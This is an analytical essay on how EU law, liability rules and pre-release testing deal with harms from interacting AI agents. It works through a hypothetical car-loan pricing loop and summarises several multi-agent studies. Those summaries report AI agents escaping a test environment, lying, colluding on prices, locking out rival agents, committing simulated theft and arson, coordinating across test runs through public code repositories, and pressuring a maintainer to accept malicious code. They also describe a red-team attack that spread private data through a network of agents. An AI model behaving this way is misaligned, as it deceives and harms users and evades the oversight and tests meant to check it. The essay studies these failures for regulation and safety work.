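According to Nugteren, the Code lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies developers should evaluate, treats interaction with other AI systems as a relevant capability, and includes techniques for safe "ecosystems" of agents among its safety measures. Defenders of existing law can fairly say that the EU has already identified the problem of interacting agents.

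Gardhouse and Oueslati write that the Code gives no guidance on how to reduce risks that arise from interactions between agents, or on whether model developers are responsible for those risks at all. Developers can test whether a model tends to collude, but this only tests one model in isolation.

Enforcement is also new. Since August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to Soares, OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had and what they have changed. Regulators are therefore using the Act, but these inquiries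 concern individual companies' agents rather than interactions between different companies' agents.

### When several agents count as one

A company might try to avoid the high-risk rules by dividing a job between agents. For example, it could use one agent to summarise job applications, another to check references and a third to rank the results. The company could then say that each agent only does paperwork, although together they decide who gets an interview.

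The May 2026 draft guidelines would prevent this. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, they treat several AI systems as a single system if they form part of a larger system and together materially influence a decision about a person. The same rule covers agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. The employer's three agents would therefore be one high-risk system, and its provider would have to assess them together. For agents that work as a team, this comes close to requiring a system-level test.

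The intended-purpose rule doesn't cover agents controlled by independent companies. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider has in mind, and a combination of agents that met by chance has no provider. When an applicant's agent negotiates with an employer's agent, the two don't share a purpose. Nugteren also concludes that the rule covers arrangements that jointly serve one high-risk purpose, but not the risks that arise between separately controlled agents.

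The guidelines are also only a draft, and the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of 2026. It doesn't appear to have done so as of early December.

### Three agents and a car loan

A hypothetical case shows how far the Act reaches. It is set in 2028, when the main rules apply, and involves three new agents. A woman asks a buyer's agent from one firm to find her a used car and a four-year loan of €9,000. The dealer uses a sales agent from another firm, and a lender uses a credit agent it built itself.

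1. The buyer's agent makes an offer for the car.
2. The sales agent asks the lender for a quote, so that it can tell the buyer what she would pay each month.
3. The credit agent treats the request as a new loan application and adds 0.3 percentage points to the interest rate, because people who apply for many loans are more likely to default.
4. The buyer's agent sees that the monthly payment has risen and makes a lower offer for the car, which takes the process back to step 2.

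After twenty rounds, the interest rate has risen from 8 percent to 14 percent. The buyer will pay about €1,260 more over four years, and 10,000 buyers like her would pay €12.6 million more.

No agent has malfunctioned. The buyer's agent was meant to haggle, the sales agent has kept its quotes up to date, and the credit agent has applied a pattern that was true of human borrowers. Each firm also sees only its own logs. The buyer's firm sees monthly payments rising for no obvious reason, the sales firm sees an ordinary series of offers and quotes, and the lender sees somebody applying for twenty loans in an afternoon.

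Only the credit agent is clearly high-risk, because it assesses whether people can repay loans. The rule on linked agents probably doesn't make the other two part of the same system, because nobody designed the three to work together on credit decisions. A lawyer might still argue that they jointly influenced a credit decision.

The Act could work quite well here. Article 9 requires the lender to consider foreseeable risks, and by 2028 a lender should probably foresee that agents will ask for many quotes. A test with an automated haggler would reveal the loop. If the lender misses it then, it could still catch it through the monitoring required by Article 72(2), which has to include interactions. The lender can solve the problem without seeing anybody else's logs, by counting all requests about the same car as one application.

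It works because one of the three agents happens to be high-risk and its provider can break the loop. If the third agent belonged to a transport company instead, and added €60 to the delivery fee after every enquiry because many enquiries usually mean high demand, the same mechanism would cost the buyer €1,200 over twenty rounds. But probably none of the agents would be high-risk, so nobody would have a duty under Articles 9, 72 or 73.

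Even in the original case, the lender would probably have no incident to report, because an overpriced loan isn't a death or a power cut and each agent performed as planned. Article 55 doesn't help much either. The developers of the underlying models may have tested them for collusion and miscoordination, but the agents didn't collude, and the loop came from a credit rule and two sets of instructions that other firms added later.

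### The same loss in court

To win a negligence case, the buyer must usually show that a firm owed her a duty of care, that it acted less carefully than a reasonable firm would, and that its carelessness caused her loss. Causation seems easier to show than carelessness, because the loop would have stopped if any of the three agents had behaved differently, so each was a cause. But each firm can say that its agent did something sensible and that the firm had no way of knowing what the other two agents would do. Many courts are also reluctant to award negligence damages for a purely financial loss when the defendant has no contract with the person who suffered it.

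Negligence becomes easier to prove once the loop is well known. A lender that ignores published reports of it can no longer claim that it was unforeseeable, and other lenders will change their agents to avoid being sued. Negligence law can therefore respond to an interaction that no regulator predicted. But the first victims may get no compensation, and agents may change so often that the next harmful loop is always a new one.

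Under product liability, a buyer must prove that a defective product caused her harm, but not that anyone was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider how a product might be affected by other products that people can be expected to use with it, which makes the directive well suited to interacting agents. But it compensates people only for injury, damage to property and loss of data, not for a purely financial loss such as a high interest rate. It would be more useful to someone run over because two companies' delivery robots misread each other's signals.

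American product law has a different difficulty, because its rules on component parts assume that a manufacturer chose the parts and assembled them. Srinivasan considers an agent that passes a job to another company's agent, which then calls a third company's. No person chose the combination, so a court would have to decide whether the first agent's developer had "assembled" a product. The rule that makes employers liable for their employees' acts has a similar problem, because it depends on who authorised the act, and nobody authorised the later agents individually.

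Joint and several liability could help when blame is divided among several firms. Under this rule, a victim can recover the whole loss from any one of the legally responsible firms, which can then claim contributions from the others. If the firm behind the buyer's agent has gone bankrupt, the lender covers that firm's share and the victim still recovers the full amount. A wealthy lender would then have a strong reason to refuse to deal with unidentified or uninsured agents, and it could impose its own safety conditions without a regulator. But the rule applies only to firms that a court has found responsible. If all three firms acted reasonably, the buyer can't recover the €1,260 from any of them.

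A buyer who overpaid by €1,260 is unlikely to sue. EU law lets consumer organisations bring some claims on behalf of many people, which could turn 10,000 such losses into a case worth €12.6 million. But someone would first have to notice that the buyers had all overpaid for the same reason.

### Finding the agent at fault

Lawsuits and incident reports depend on somebody working out afterwards which agent went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could do this, using logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Human experts first marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure. The models tested included OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest reasoning models of its time. Nugteren reports that the best results were 53.5 percent accuracy in naming the agent and 14.2 percent in naming the step. The experts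 themselves needed more than 30 hours and several rounds of discussion, and they were uncertain about 15 to 30 percent of the cases.

Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. A method that identifies the right agent 53.5 percent of the time barely meets that standard on average. Its low accuracy in identifying steps may matter more, because a court deciding whether a developer was careless needs to know what the agent did wrong and what the developer should have done about it.

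Current models would probably do much better than the old ones in this experiment. But Zhang and colleagues gave their models a log of the whole conversation, which investigators often won't have. In the car loan case, three firms each hold a third of the log. For each failure, the experts had also marked one agent as responsible, whereas no agent was at fault in the car loan case.

Better records would help victims prove that an agent went wrong, but the law also needs a rule about who pays for the harm when every agent worked as intended.

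### Proposed repairs

The legal scholars Yousefi, Billi and Rotolo propose a "Risk Jump", in which an agent becomes high-risk once its autonomy passes a certain level, whatever it does. Nugteren, who describes their proposal, would consider both how far an agent acts without being asked and how sensitive its tools are. An agent that can only search the web would face fewer duties than one that can move money. In the delivery fee case, the buyer's agent might then have been high-risk, which would have required its developer to analyse its interactions.

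The Commission can add high-risk uses to the list without passing a new law, but only within the eight areas the list already covers. A rule for autonomous agents in every field would therefore probably need new legislation. Defenders of the present rules can also object that if every highly autonomous agent were classed as high-risk, many useful and mostly harmless ones might have to leave the European market. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent currently can't satisfy the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider can't trace.

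Joint incident reports would bring the scattered evidence together. Developers of general-purpose models report to the AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, so one incident can produce two incomplete reports. Nugteren proposes criteria for joint investigations, minimum expectations for what companies share, a coordinating role for the AI Office, and a way for users and researchers to report suspected cases. If the three firms in the car loan case had combined their records, an investigator could have found the loop in minutes.

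Companies have reasons to resist sharing their records, which may contain trade secrets, and a frank report can become evidence against the firm that wrote it. Competing firms that share data about prices may also break competition law. A public investigator could avoid some of these problems by collecting the logs without showing any firm the others' data. The 2026 amendment already gives the AI Office part of this power by letting it order the operators it supervises to give access to their AI systems and keep relevant data. But the Office doesn't supervise every agent, and someone would have to tell it about the incident before the logs disappeared.

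Srinivasan would make traceability compulsory. Whenever one agent passed work to another, the companies would have to record which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. Defenders of existing law can reply that liability will lead firms to keep such records anyway, since a good log can prove a firm's innocence. But a firm that expects to be blamed may prefer to have no log, since it could be used as evidence against the firm. Even if nine out of ten firms keep usable records, a chain of ten independent firms has a complete record only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, of the time.

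The law would also need to decide who pays. Srinivasan suggests three possibilities: joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. The choice affects how careful firms are. Suppose a €5 million precaution would have prevented the €12.6 million loss on the car loans. None of the three firms will take it alone if each expects to pay a third of the loss, or €4.2 million, but a firm that expects to pay the whole loss will. A presumption against the coordinator works well when one agent delegates tasks to others, but the car loans had no coordinator. A lawmaker could instead put the loss on the firm best able to break the loop, which in that case was the lender.

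A court could also presume that any firm without a usable log contributed to the harm. Firms would then have a financial reason to keep logs, and no inspector would have to check them in advance. This would be a new rule, but it would apply only after harm occurred, so people who oppose pre-release approval could accept it without giving up their main argument.

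## Whether tests before release can reveal how agents will interact

The lender in the car loan case could probably have found the loop before release by running its credit agent with a buyer's agent and a sales agent for an afternoon. Developers rarely publish such tests. In August 2026, Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found almost no multi-agent tests in system cards, the documents in which developers report a new model's test results. The exceptions were Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated competition between vending businesses, and some basic tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

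The vending competition has already proved useful. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels and refuse refunds in the game. Anthropic blamed that training and some business training, left both out of Claude Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

### Building a system-level test

In their 2025 guide, Reid and colleagues recommend simulation as the main way to test a multi-agent system before deployment. The agents are real, but the environment is virtual. A test of the car loan agents could have six steps:

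1. Assemble the agents. Testers give all three the models, instructions, tools and memory that they will have in use, and connect them through the same channels and safeguards. A new tool or a reworded instruction effectively makes a different agent.
2. Choose partners and incentives. Some buyers' agents are patient and others are in a hurry, and the dealers' agents run on several different models.
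3. Run many rounds. An agent's next action depends on everything that has happened so far. Each quote added only 0.3 percentage points to the interest rate, so a test that stopped after one quote would have found nothing alarming.
4. Add faults. Testers delay messages, switch off a tool, withhold a fact or replace one agent with a malfunctioning one.
5. Measure the outcome for the group. Each agent did its own job properly, so the useful number is the final interest rate, compared with the rate for a buyer who has no agent.
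6. Run a small pilot with real buyers.

Reid and colleagues would test agents first in simple simulations, then in a realistic but isolated sandbox, and then in a pilot, before deploying them fully with monitoring. If the results of one stage contradict those of the previous one, the testers should find out why before they continue. A pilot can mislead because people usually supervise it more closely than they will the finished system, and they may quietly fix coordination problems that will reappear once they supervise less.

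A test is valid to the extent that its result supports the conclusion somebody draws from it. Reid and colleagues distinguish five kinds of validity, and the car loan test could fail on any of them:

| Validity | Question | How the car loan test could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the relevant cases? | No simulated buyer asks for more than three quotes |
| Criterion | Do the results predict real outcomes? | Agents with high scores get real buyers no better loans |
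| Construct | Does the test measure what matters? | It counts completed sales, including those where the buyer overpays |
| External | Do the results carry over to other settings? | The simulated lender answers at once, but real lenders take a day |
| Consequential | What happens if people rely on a wrong result? | The lender stops monitoring because its agent passed |

### Five towns with the same rules

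Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test in *Emergence World*. They built five copies of a simulated town with more than 40 locations, put ten agents in each copy, and ran them for 15 days. The roles, rules and starting resources were the same in every copy. Agents needed credits to recharge their energy, and they died if it ran out. They could pass new laws with 70 percent of the vote. They could also punch one another, steal credits and burn down buildings, although the rules forbade all three.

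In four towns, every agent ran on the same model. The fifth had two agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok 4.1 Fast and three on Gemini 3 Flash.

| Town | Survivors | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 of 10 | None | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98 percent in favour |
| Grok | None, all dead within four days | Rapid violence and arson | A few proposals |
| Gemini | 10 of 10 | Rose steadily for all 15 days | Moderate |
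| GPT-5-mini | None | Very few | None |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 237, mostly early | The most votes, with much disagreement |

The towns' crime figures diverged within the first week, and by then the general outcomes were nearly settled. If other systems behave the same way, a one-week test could warn of failures that take longer to develop. However, Akkil and colleagues only suggest this. They noticed the early signs in runs whose endings they already knew and did not use them to predict new runs.

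Agents also behaved differently in mixed company. These are the shares of each model's actions that broke the rules against violence, theft and arson:

| Model | Among its own kind | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it, so certifying a model in isolation is incomplete at best. The figures for Grok support this much better than those for Claude. Grok agents committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions in the mixed town, compared with about 105 expected at their rate in the all-Grok town. Claude's increase consists of three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one agent. Even the Grok comparison is uncertain, because the all-Grok town lasted only four days and was collapsing throughout.

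An agent's model didn't determine its behaviour either. In the mixed town, two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 violations, while the third committed three.

The choice of measure affected which town appeared safest. The Claude town had no crimes, but it had the most confirmed fraud, with 18 cases in which an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none when it had some. Lies were also hard to count. A language model that searched the logs flagged 28 deceptions in the mixed town, but the town's records confirmed only 12. In some of the other cases, the agent had truthfully reported a theft or a fire.

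Akkil and colleagues say they ran each town "several times" but don't give the number, and they report one representative run of each. They say the general pattern was the same every time, but a few runs can't establish that a town is stable. If they ran the Claude town three times, for example, it could collapse in 63 percent of runs on average and still have a 5 percent chance of surviving all three.

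The setting also encouraged some of the crime. The instructions told agents that they could restore their "influence" by physically asserting dominance, including by punching, but reminded them that violence was criminal. One agent's role told it to "take what you can". The models were cheaper versions that newer ones have since replaced. All the authors work for Emergence AI, which built the platform and benefits commercially if people believe that ordinary tests miss important problems. They have released their instructions and logs, so outsiders can check the results.

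### Short experiments with many repeats

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes shorter tests, some of which the company repeated hundreds of times. In one, three copies of the same Claude model had to translate the same program, each into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Each soon assumed the others were deliberately obstructing it, and they began to shut down one another's software and lock one another out.

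Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model. With Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, 98 percent ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled. Capability doesn't fully explain the results, since the strongest models often locked out their rivals before making peace. A test with one agent would have revealed no problem, because each of the three instructions was reasonable by itself.

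In a pricing game, Anthropic gave between three and eight sellers the same wholesale costs and told each to maximise its own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Here the researchers could read the agreement, whereas the German petrol data only suggested collusion. A regulator could run a test like this cheaply, perhaps in only a few rounds.

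Some failures came from agents making similar choices. When many agents shared a computer system that could run only a limited number of jobs, they sent it requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

Groups also made worse decisions than individuals. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. All four agents knew the facts that favoured the wrong option, but each knew only some of the facts that showed which option was right. Across 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups of the other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so testing agents individually would have greatly overstated how well a group would do.

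Test results also depended on the number of agents. When agents built a computer game together, the share of their code changes that reached the final product fell as the group grew from 10 agents to 80, steeply for the two oldest models. A developer that tested only 10 agents would have overestimated this share for larger groups.

All these agents were Claude models, and Anthropic tested its own products. Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more because they will have different histories and developers. It also designed several of the experiments to provoke trouble, so the rates can't be applied directly to ordinary use.

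### Attacking a live network

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) comes closer to ordinary conditions. The researchers attacked a live internal platform where more than 100 agents, running on several OpenAI models, acted for different people. The agents were always on and had been interacting for weeks, posting in forums, sending private messages, trading goods and exchanging money. The platform had some protections, including limits on tool use and a 30-minute wait between posts.

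The researchers found four kinds of failure that tests of single agents couldn't have revealed:

- Propagation: one malicious message passed through all six agents in a test group, and each gave away private data. It circulated for more than 12 minutes and used over 100 model calls at the owners' expense.
- Amplification: a false accusation against one agent drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented supporting evidence. A single agent wrote 108 of the comments.
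- Trust capture: agents that tried to verify a claim asked other agents that the attacker controlled.
- Invisibility: private information reached the attacker through agents that didn't know they were helping, so no single agent's record revealed where the attack had started.

A few agents also became more cautious without anyone telling them to. One wrote a post about privacy that became popular, and others later echoed it when they refused attacks that had worked before. This is encouraging for safety, but it makes testing harder because the attacks changed the network that the researchers were testing. Testers can't restart a live network from the same point, as they can with a simulation.

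Microsoft Research presents these as case studies and doesn't say how often such attacks succeed. The cases show that the failures are possible, which is enough to justify some protections, such as limits on how far a message can travel. A regulator that wanted to approve only networks below a certain failure rate would need many more trials.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose testers want to rule out a failure that occurs in more than one run in 1,000. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent runs contain no failure is

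(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each independent run has a 0.001 chance of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is 0.999ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.001, testers need enough failure-free runs to bring this chance down to 5 percent or less, which takes 2,995, or about 3,000. In general, they need roughly 3/p runs without a failure to show with the same confidence that the rate is below p.

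That covers one combination of agents. If a market has 20 types of agent, full coverage takes far more:

| What the testers cover | Combinations | Failure-free runs |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | 1 | 3,000 |
| Every pair | 190 | 570,000 |
| Every group of three | 1,140 | 3.4 million |
| Every group of five | 15,504 | 46.5 million |

The Alan Turing Institute's *Multi-Agent System Testing*, a short guide to the technique, concludes that comprehensive testing is infeasible with more than a small number of agents. Running half a million short negotiations might be practical, but 3,000 runs of a 15-day simulation with ten agents would take 123 years if done one after another. Doing them all at once would require running 30,000 agents.

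Even the totals in the table are too low for some purposes. A pair that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 runs without failing. If all 190 pairs failed at that rate, nine or ten of them would be expected to pass. To be 95 percent confident that no pair fails that often, testers would need about 1.6 million runs in total, and for groups of five they would need about 196 million. Updating one of the 20 agents also makes the results for 19 pairs and 3,876 groups of five out of date. At 3,000 runs each, retesting would take 57,000 runs for the pairs and 11.6 million for the groups of five.

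One failure in 1,000 may also be far too many. If agents made 10 million deals a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about 3 million test runs for each pair of agents.

The formula also assumes that the runs don't affect one another, but agents have already violated this assumption. Anderson describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs. If 3,000 runs can influence one another, they may provide no more evidence than far fewer independent runs.

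### Ways to test less

Testers can choose groups at random, in proportion to how often they expect each group to meet. They then need only about 3,000 failure-free runs in total, instead of 46.5 million, to put an upper limit on the average failure rate across the market. But a low average doesn't rule out one very dangerous combination. If all 15,504 groups of five are equally likely and one of them always fails, 3,000 random runs have only about an 18 percent chance of including it. The method also requires testers to predict which agents will meet.

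Testing several pairs at once also reduces the number of runs. A group of five agents contains ten pairs, and with 20 types of agent, 21 well-chosen groups can cover every pair. Running each group 3,000 times takes 63,000 runs instead of 570,000. This works if each failure arises between two agents and the other three in the group neither cause nor prevent it.

Some evidence suggests that testing only two models at a time can understate how much an agent's underlying model affects the response it gets from other agents. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, simulated 214 social networks whose agents ran on two, three or four different models, and measured how many comments each agent's posts attracted. The agent's underlying model explained 10.2 percent of the variation when there were two models, 15.6 percent when there were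 three and 31.7 percent when there were four.

However, this result concerns comments rather than harm. The networks with more models also had more agents, from 20 up to 40, so the number of models may not be the only cause. The result is still a good reason to test some larger groups as well as pairs.

Simulation saves time and spares real customers, but it relies on the simulated market resembling the real one. Reid and colleagues suggest a safety factor to allow for the difference. If agents fail at rate p in simulation, the testers plan for a rate of p × n, with a larger n when they trust the simulation less. With a failure rate of 0.2 percent and a safety factor of 5, they would plan for 1 percent. However, if they saw no failures, they would plan for none, whatever the safety factor. It would be better to multiply the highest failure rate that the test hasn't ruled out. After 3,000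 runs without a failure, this is 0.1 percent, and the same safety factor raises it to 0.5 percent.

Stress tests reduce the number of test runs the most. Suppose a payment service breaks down during one deal in 1,000, and half of those breakdowns cause an agent to pay twice. Double payment then happens in one deal in 2,000, and testers would need about 6,000 ordinary runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. If they switch off the payment service in every run, they need only five runs for the same chance.

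For this reason, Reid and colleagues prefer stress tests to long series of normal runs for finding rare failures. But the testers have to think of the fault first. They also can't tell how often double payment will happen in practice unless they know how often the payment service breaks down.

### Rivals' agents and shared test sites

All these calculations assume that the testers have access to the agents. A developer can usually buy access to a rival's released agent, but not to one that the rival plans to release next month and may want to keep secret. A record of the test could also reveal valuable information, such as the lowest price a dealer's agent will accept.

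The developer can instead build its own imitation of the rival's agent, but the imitation will share the developer's assumptions and probably run on the same model as the developer's own agent. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents on the same model independently gave a piece of work the same name. Agents this similar are poor substitutes for a rival's agent in a test. A regulator could publish standard agents to test against, called seed agents, but developers would still not know how their agents behave with real rivals.

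A public institute such as America's CAISI could run competing developers' agents together and give each developer only the record of its own agent's actions and a general description of any failure.

In March 2026, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) sought a partner to build an arena where anyone in the world could compete in live, adversarial challenges for multi-million-pound prizes (*Request for Proposal*, 2026). One aim is to measure how groups of agents fail at security, and another is to test the tools and research ARIA funds. The arena could produce good public evidence, but contestants will choose what to enter, and the plan doesn't require developers to submit commercial agents before releasing them.

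The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals, says that a lack of realistic and reproducible test sites is holding the field back. It calls for sites that are large, secure, reproducible and faithful to the behaviour of the most advanced agents, with a clear account of when their results apply elsewhere. Size and fidelity conflict because thousands of advanced agents are expensive to run, so the foundation suggests using smaller models trained to imitate them. This makes large tests affordable, but their accuracy then depends on how well the smaller models imitate the advanced agents.

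Security conflicts with realism in a similar way. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) points out that joining different kinds of test environment can fill gaps in the evidence but can also create a path for commands or data to escape. Anderson gives an example of this kind of danger from a cybersecurity test by the AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. A site that held unreleased agents from several developers would need strong isolation, which would also cut the agents off from the live websites and customers that make a test realistic.

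A shared site would also need a rule for when two agents fail together. If a new buyer's agent and an established dealer's agent fall into a harmful loop, either developer could break the loop. Holding back the new agent is simplest because nobody depends on it yet. But this would let established companies keep badly behaved agents on the market and make newcomers adapt to them. The institute could instead work out which developer could fix the problem more cheaply and give that developer a deadline.

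### What a passed test can rule out

Joint tests are good at finding failures that are common and appear quickly. Almost any test that runs agents together and measures the right thing will catch agents that agree on prices within three rounds or flood a shared system as soon as they start. Tests can also find rarer failures when somebody suspects the cause and can trigger it deliberately. A check before release could catch a large enough share of both kinds to justify requiring one.

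The same check would catch few of the failures that depend on an untested combination of agents, take months to develop, or need an attacker who adapts to the defences. A safe result in a small group also cannot guarantee safety in a larger population, as Crawley and Tanaka argue. Repeating the test would not solve any of these problems, because every run would have the same agents, duration and group size.

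A regulator could therefore require developers to limit their claims about a passed test to the conditions tested. The lender might state that in 3,000 simulated purchases, with four named buyers' agents and up to 30 quotes per car, no buyer's interest rate rose by more than half a point. Readers could then work out that the test rules out a failure rate above about 0.1 percent in that simulation, but provides no evidence about a fifth buyer's agent that is released a month later and asks for 200 quotes.

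## Whether agents can be certified without being tested together

Testing every combination of agents would take far too many runs, and rival developers don't want to share unreleased agents. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a regulator publish a few seed agents and that each developer test its own agent against them in private. If the pass mark is right, every agent that passes is safe with every other agent that passes, even though no two of them have been tested together.

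Setting the pass mark is the hard part, because two agents can each be safe with every seed agent and still be dangerous to each other. The ETH Zurich researchers tried the idea on simulated cars and warehouse robots. They mention language-model agents as a possible use but didn't test any.

### Three definitions

- A set of agents is compatible if no group drawn from it can produce an unacceptable outcome, whatever the arrangement and however many copies of each agent the group contains.
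- An agent is seed-compatible if it and the seed agents together form a compatible set.
- An agent is future-proof if it can join any compatible set that contains the seed, and the set stays compatible.

To state this formally, let an arrangement be a finite list of agents, in which the same agent may appear several times. Φ(a) is the set of outcomes that arrangement a can produce, and U is the set of unacceptable outcomes. A set F is compatible if

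Φ(a) ∩ U = ∅ for every arrangement a of agents from F.

The regulator's seed, F₀, must be compatible. An agent π is seed-compatible if F₀ ∪ {π} is compatible. It is future-proof if F ∪ {π} is compatible for every compatible set F that contains F₀.

Future-proof agents are always safe with one another, because the regulator can start with the seed and add them one at a time. By definition, the set stays compatible after each addition.

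### Agents on a line

Li and colleagues explain the idea with points in a plane, but it is simpler in one dimension. Each agent is represented by a number, and a group is safe if no two members' numbers differ by more than 10.

Suppose the only seed agent is at 0. Agents at 9 and −9 are both within 10 of it, so both are seed-compatible, but they are 18 apart and therefore unsafe together. The only future-proof position is 0 itself. An agent at 1, for example, is unsafe with a seed-compatible agent at −10.

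Adding a second seed agent has a surprising effect:

| Seed agents | Seed-compatible positions | Future-proof positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 to 10 | 0 only |
| 0 and 6 | −4 to 10 | 0 to 6 |
| 0 and 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |

A larger seed leaves fewer seed-compatible agents but more future-proof ones, because a future-proof agent has to be safe with fewer possible partners. With seeds at 0 and 10, all seed-compatible agents are safe with one another.

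The drawback of the larger seed is that it excludes some agents. An agent at −3, for example, is compatible with either of the smaller seeds but not with the largest. In effect, the regulator has chosen a convention, like a country choosing which side of the road to drive on. Cars built for either side might pass a test on an empty road, but if the regulator adds one oncoming car that keeps left, only cars that keep left will pass.

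The pass mark also depends on what the test records. With seeds at 0 and 6, the future-proof agents are those within 6 of both seeds, so a developer that can measure distances can identify all of them. But if the test reports only "safe" or "unsafe", agents at 5 and 8 get identical results, although only the one at 5 is future-proof.

### Why the method works, and where it stops

The general proofs use maximal compatible sets, which are compatible sets that contain the seed and would become incompatible if any other agent were added. With seeds at 0 and 6, these are the intervals of length 10 that contain both seeds, ranging from [−4, 6] to [0, 10].

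The seed-compatible agents are exactly those that belong to at least one maximal set. If an agent is safe with the seed, adding other agents to the pair until no more fit produces a maximal set. Conversely, any part of a compatible set is compatible, so every member of a maximal set is safe with the seed. A regulator can therefore safely admit every seed-compatible agent only if there is just one maximal set. If there were two, merging them would produce an incompatible set, because no other agent can be safely added to either.

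The future-proof agents are exactly those that belong to every maximal set. A future-proof agent can safely join any maximal set, but no outside agent can be added to such a set, so it must already be a member of each. Conversely, any compatible group that includes the seed is part of some maximal set, so an agent that belongs to all the maximal sets can safely join the group.

This explains why a larger seed can admit more future-proof agents. A maximal set has to contain every seed agent, so adding an agent to the seed can only rule out maximal sets, and the remaining sets have at least as many agents in common.

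The last result limits what a developer can learn from the seed alone. A seed-only test can use any experiment that involves only the seed agents and copies of the new agent. If two agents are doubles, meaning they produce the same outcomes in all these experiments, the test must pass both or fail both. A test that never passes an unsafe agent must therefore reject every future-proof agent that has an unsafe double. Li and colleagues call future-proof agents without unsafe doubles separable, and no seed-only test can safely approve any others. Recording more detail in the experiments can reduce the number of doubles.

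### Braking cars

The first case study in the paper is a line of cars travelling at the same speed, v, with the same gap, g, between them. The cars differ in how hard they brake, b, and how long they take to react, τ. When the leading car makes an emergency stop, the others must stop without hitting the car in front. From the moment of the alarm, a car travels

h = vτ + v²/(2b).

Suppose v is 20 metres per second, g is 20 metres, and every car reacts in half a second, during which it covers 10 metres. Once its brakes are on, a hard-braking car needs 25 metres to stop, the seed car needs 32 and a soft-braking car needs 40.

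- The soft-braking car can follow the seed car. It needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres and has 20 + 32 = 52.
- The seed car can follow the hard-braking car. It needs 42 metres and has 45.
- The soft-braking car can't follow the hard-braking car. It needs 50 metres and has only 45, so it crashes.

The hard-braking car and the soft-braking car are each safe with the seed car, but they aren't safe with each other. Li and colleagues show that a future-proof car must brake no harder than the hardest-braking seed car. Its stopping distance must also be no longer than the longest among the seed cars, unless it could safely follow the hardest-braking car anyone might build. A regulator that added the hard-braking car to the seed would exclude the soft-braking one, and vice versa.

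Here a seed-only test can identify every future-proof car. The tester runs the new car behind a copy of itself, behind the seed car, and in front of the seed car, and measures the smallest gap each time. From these three gaps, the tester can calculate the car's reaction time and braking rate exactly.

### Warehouse robots

The second case study is less encouraging. Robots deliver goods on a grid, and each checks some of eight nearby cells and gives way if another robot is in one of them. Each design checks a different set of cells, which gives 2⁸, or 256, designs. The researchers simulated 360 sets of starting points and goals on three maps, with four to six robots at a time, and counted collisions and failures to finish in time as unacceptable.

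Only 38 of the 256 designs worked with copies of themselves. Of these, 18 gave way to the left, 16 to the right and four to both sides. Robots that gave way to the left always collided with robots that gave way to the right. The 38 designs formed 96 maximal compatible sets. Most of these sets were pairs, and the largest contained five designs, so even the best seed would admit at most five designs.

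The choice of seed greatly affected how many of those five designs were future-proof. When the seed was design 5 alone, only design 5 was future-proof. Adding design 2 to the seed made only those two future-proof, while adding design 1 instead made all five future-proof. Companies whose products depended on this choice would have good reason to lobby over it, and Li and colleagues have no general method for making it.

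The simulations recorded only whether a collision or a delay occurred. Every seed-compatible design produced neither, so the test couldn't distinguish future-proof designs from the rest. A sound test based on these results would have had to reject every design unless the seed left only one maximal set. Recording the robots' full paths might have helped.

New designs can also weaken an old certificate. Suppose every agent on the line is between 0 and 10, and the only seed is at 0. All of these agents are future-proof. If somebody then invents agents with negative positions, an agent at 9 loses its guarantee even though it hasn't changed. The regulator can restore the guarantee by adding a seed at 10, but that excludes the new agents.

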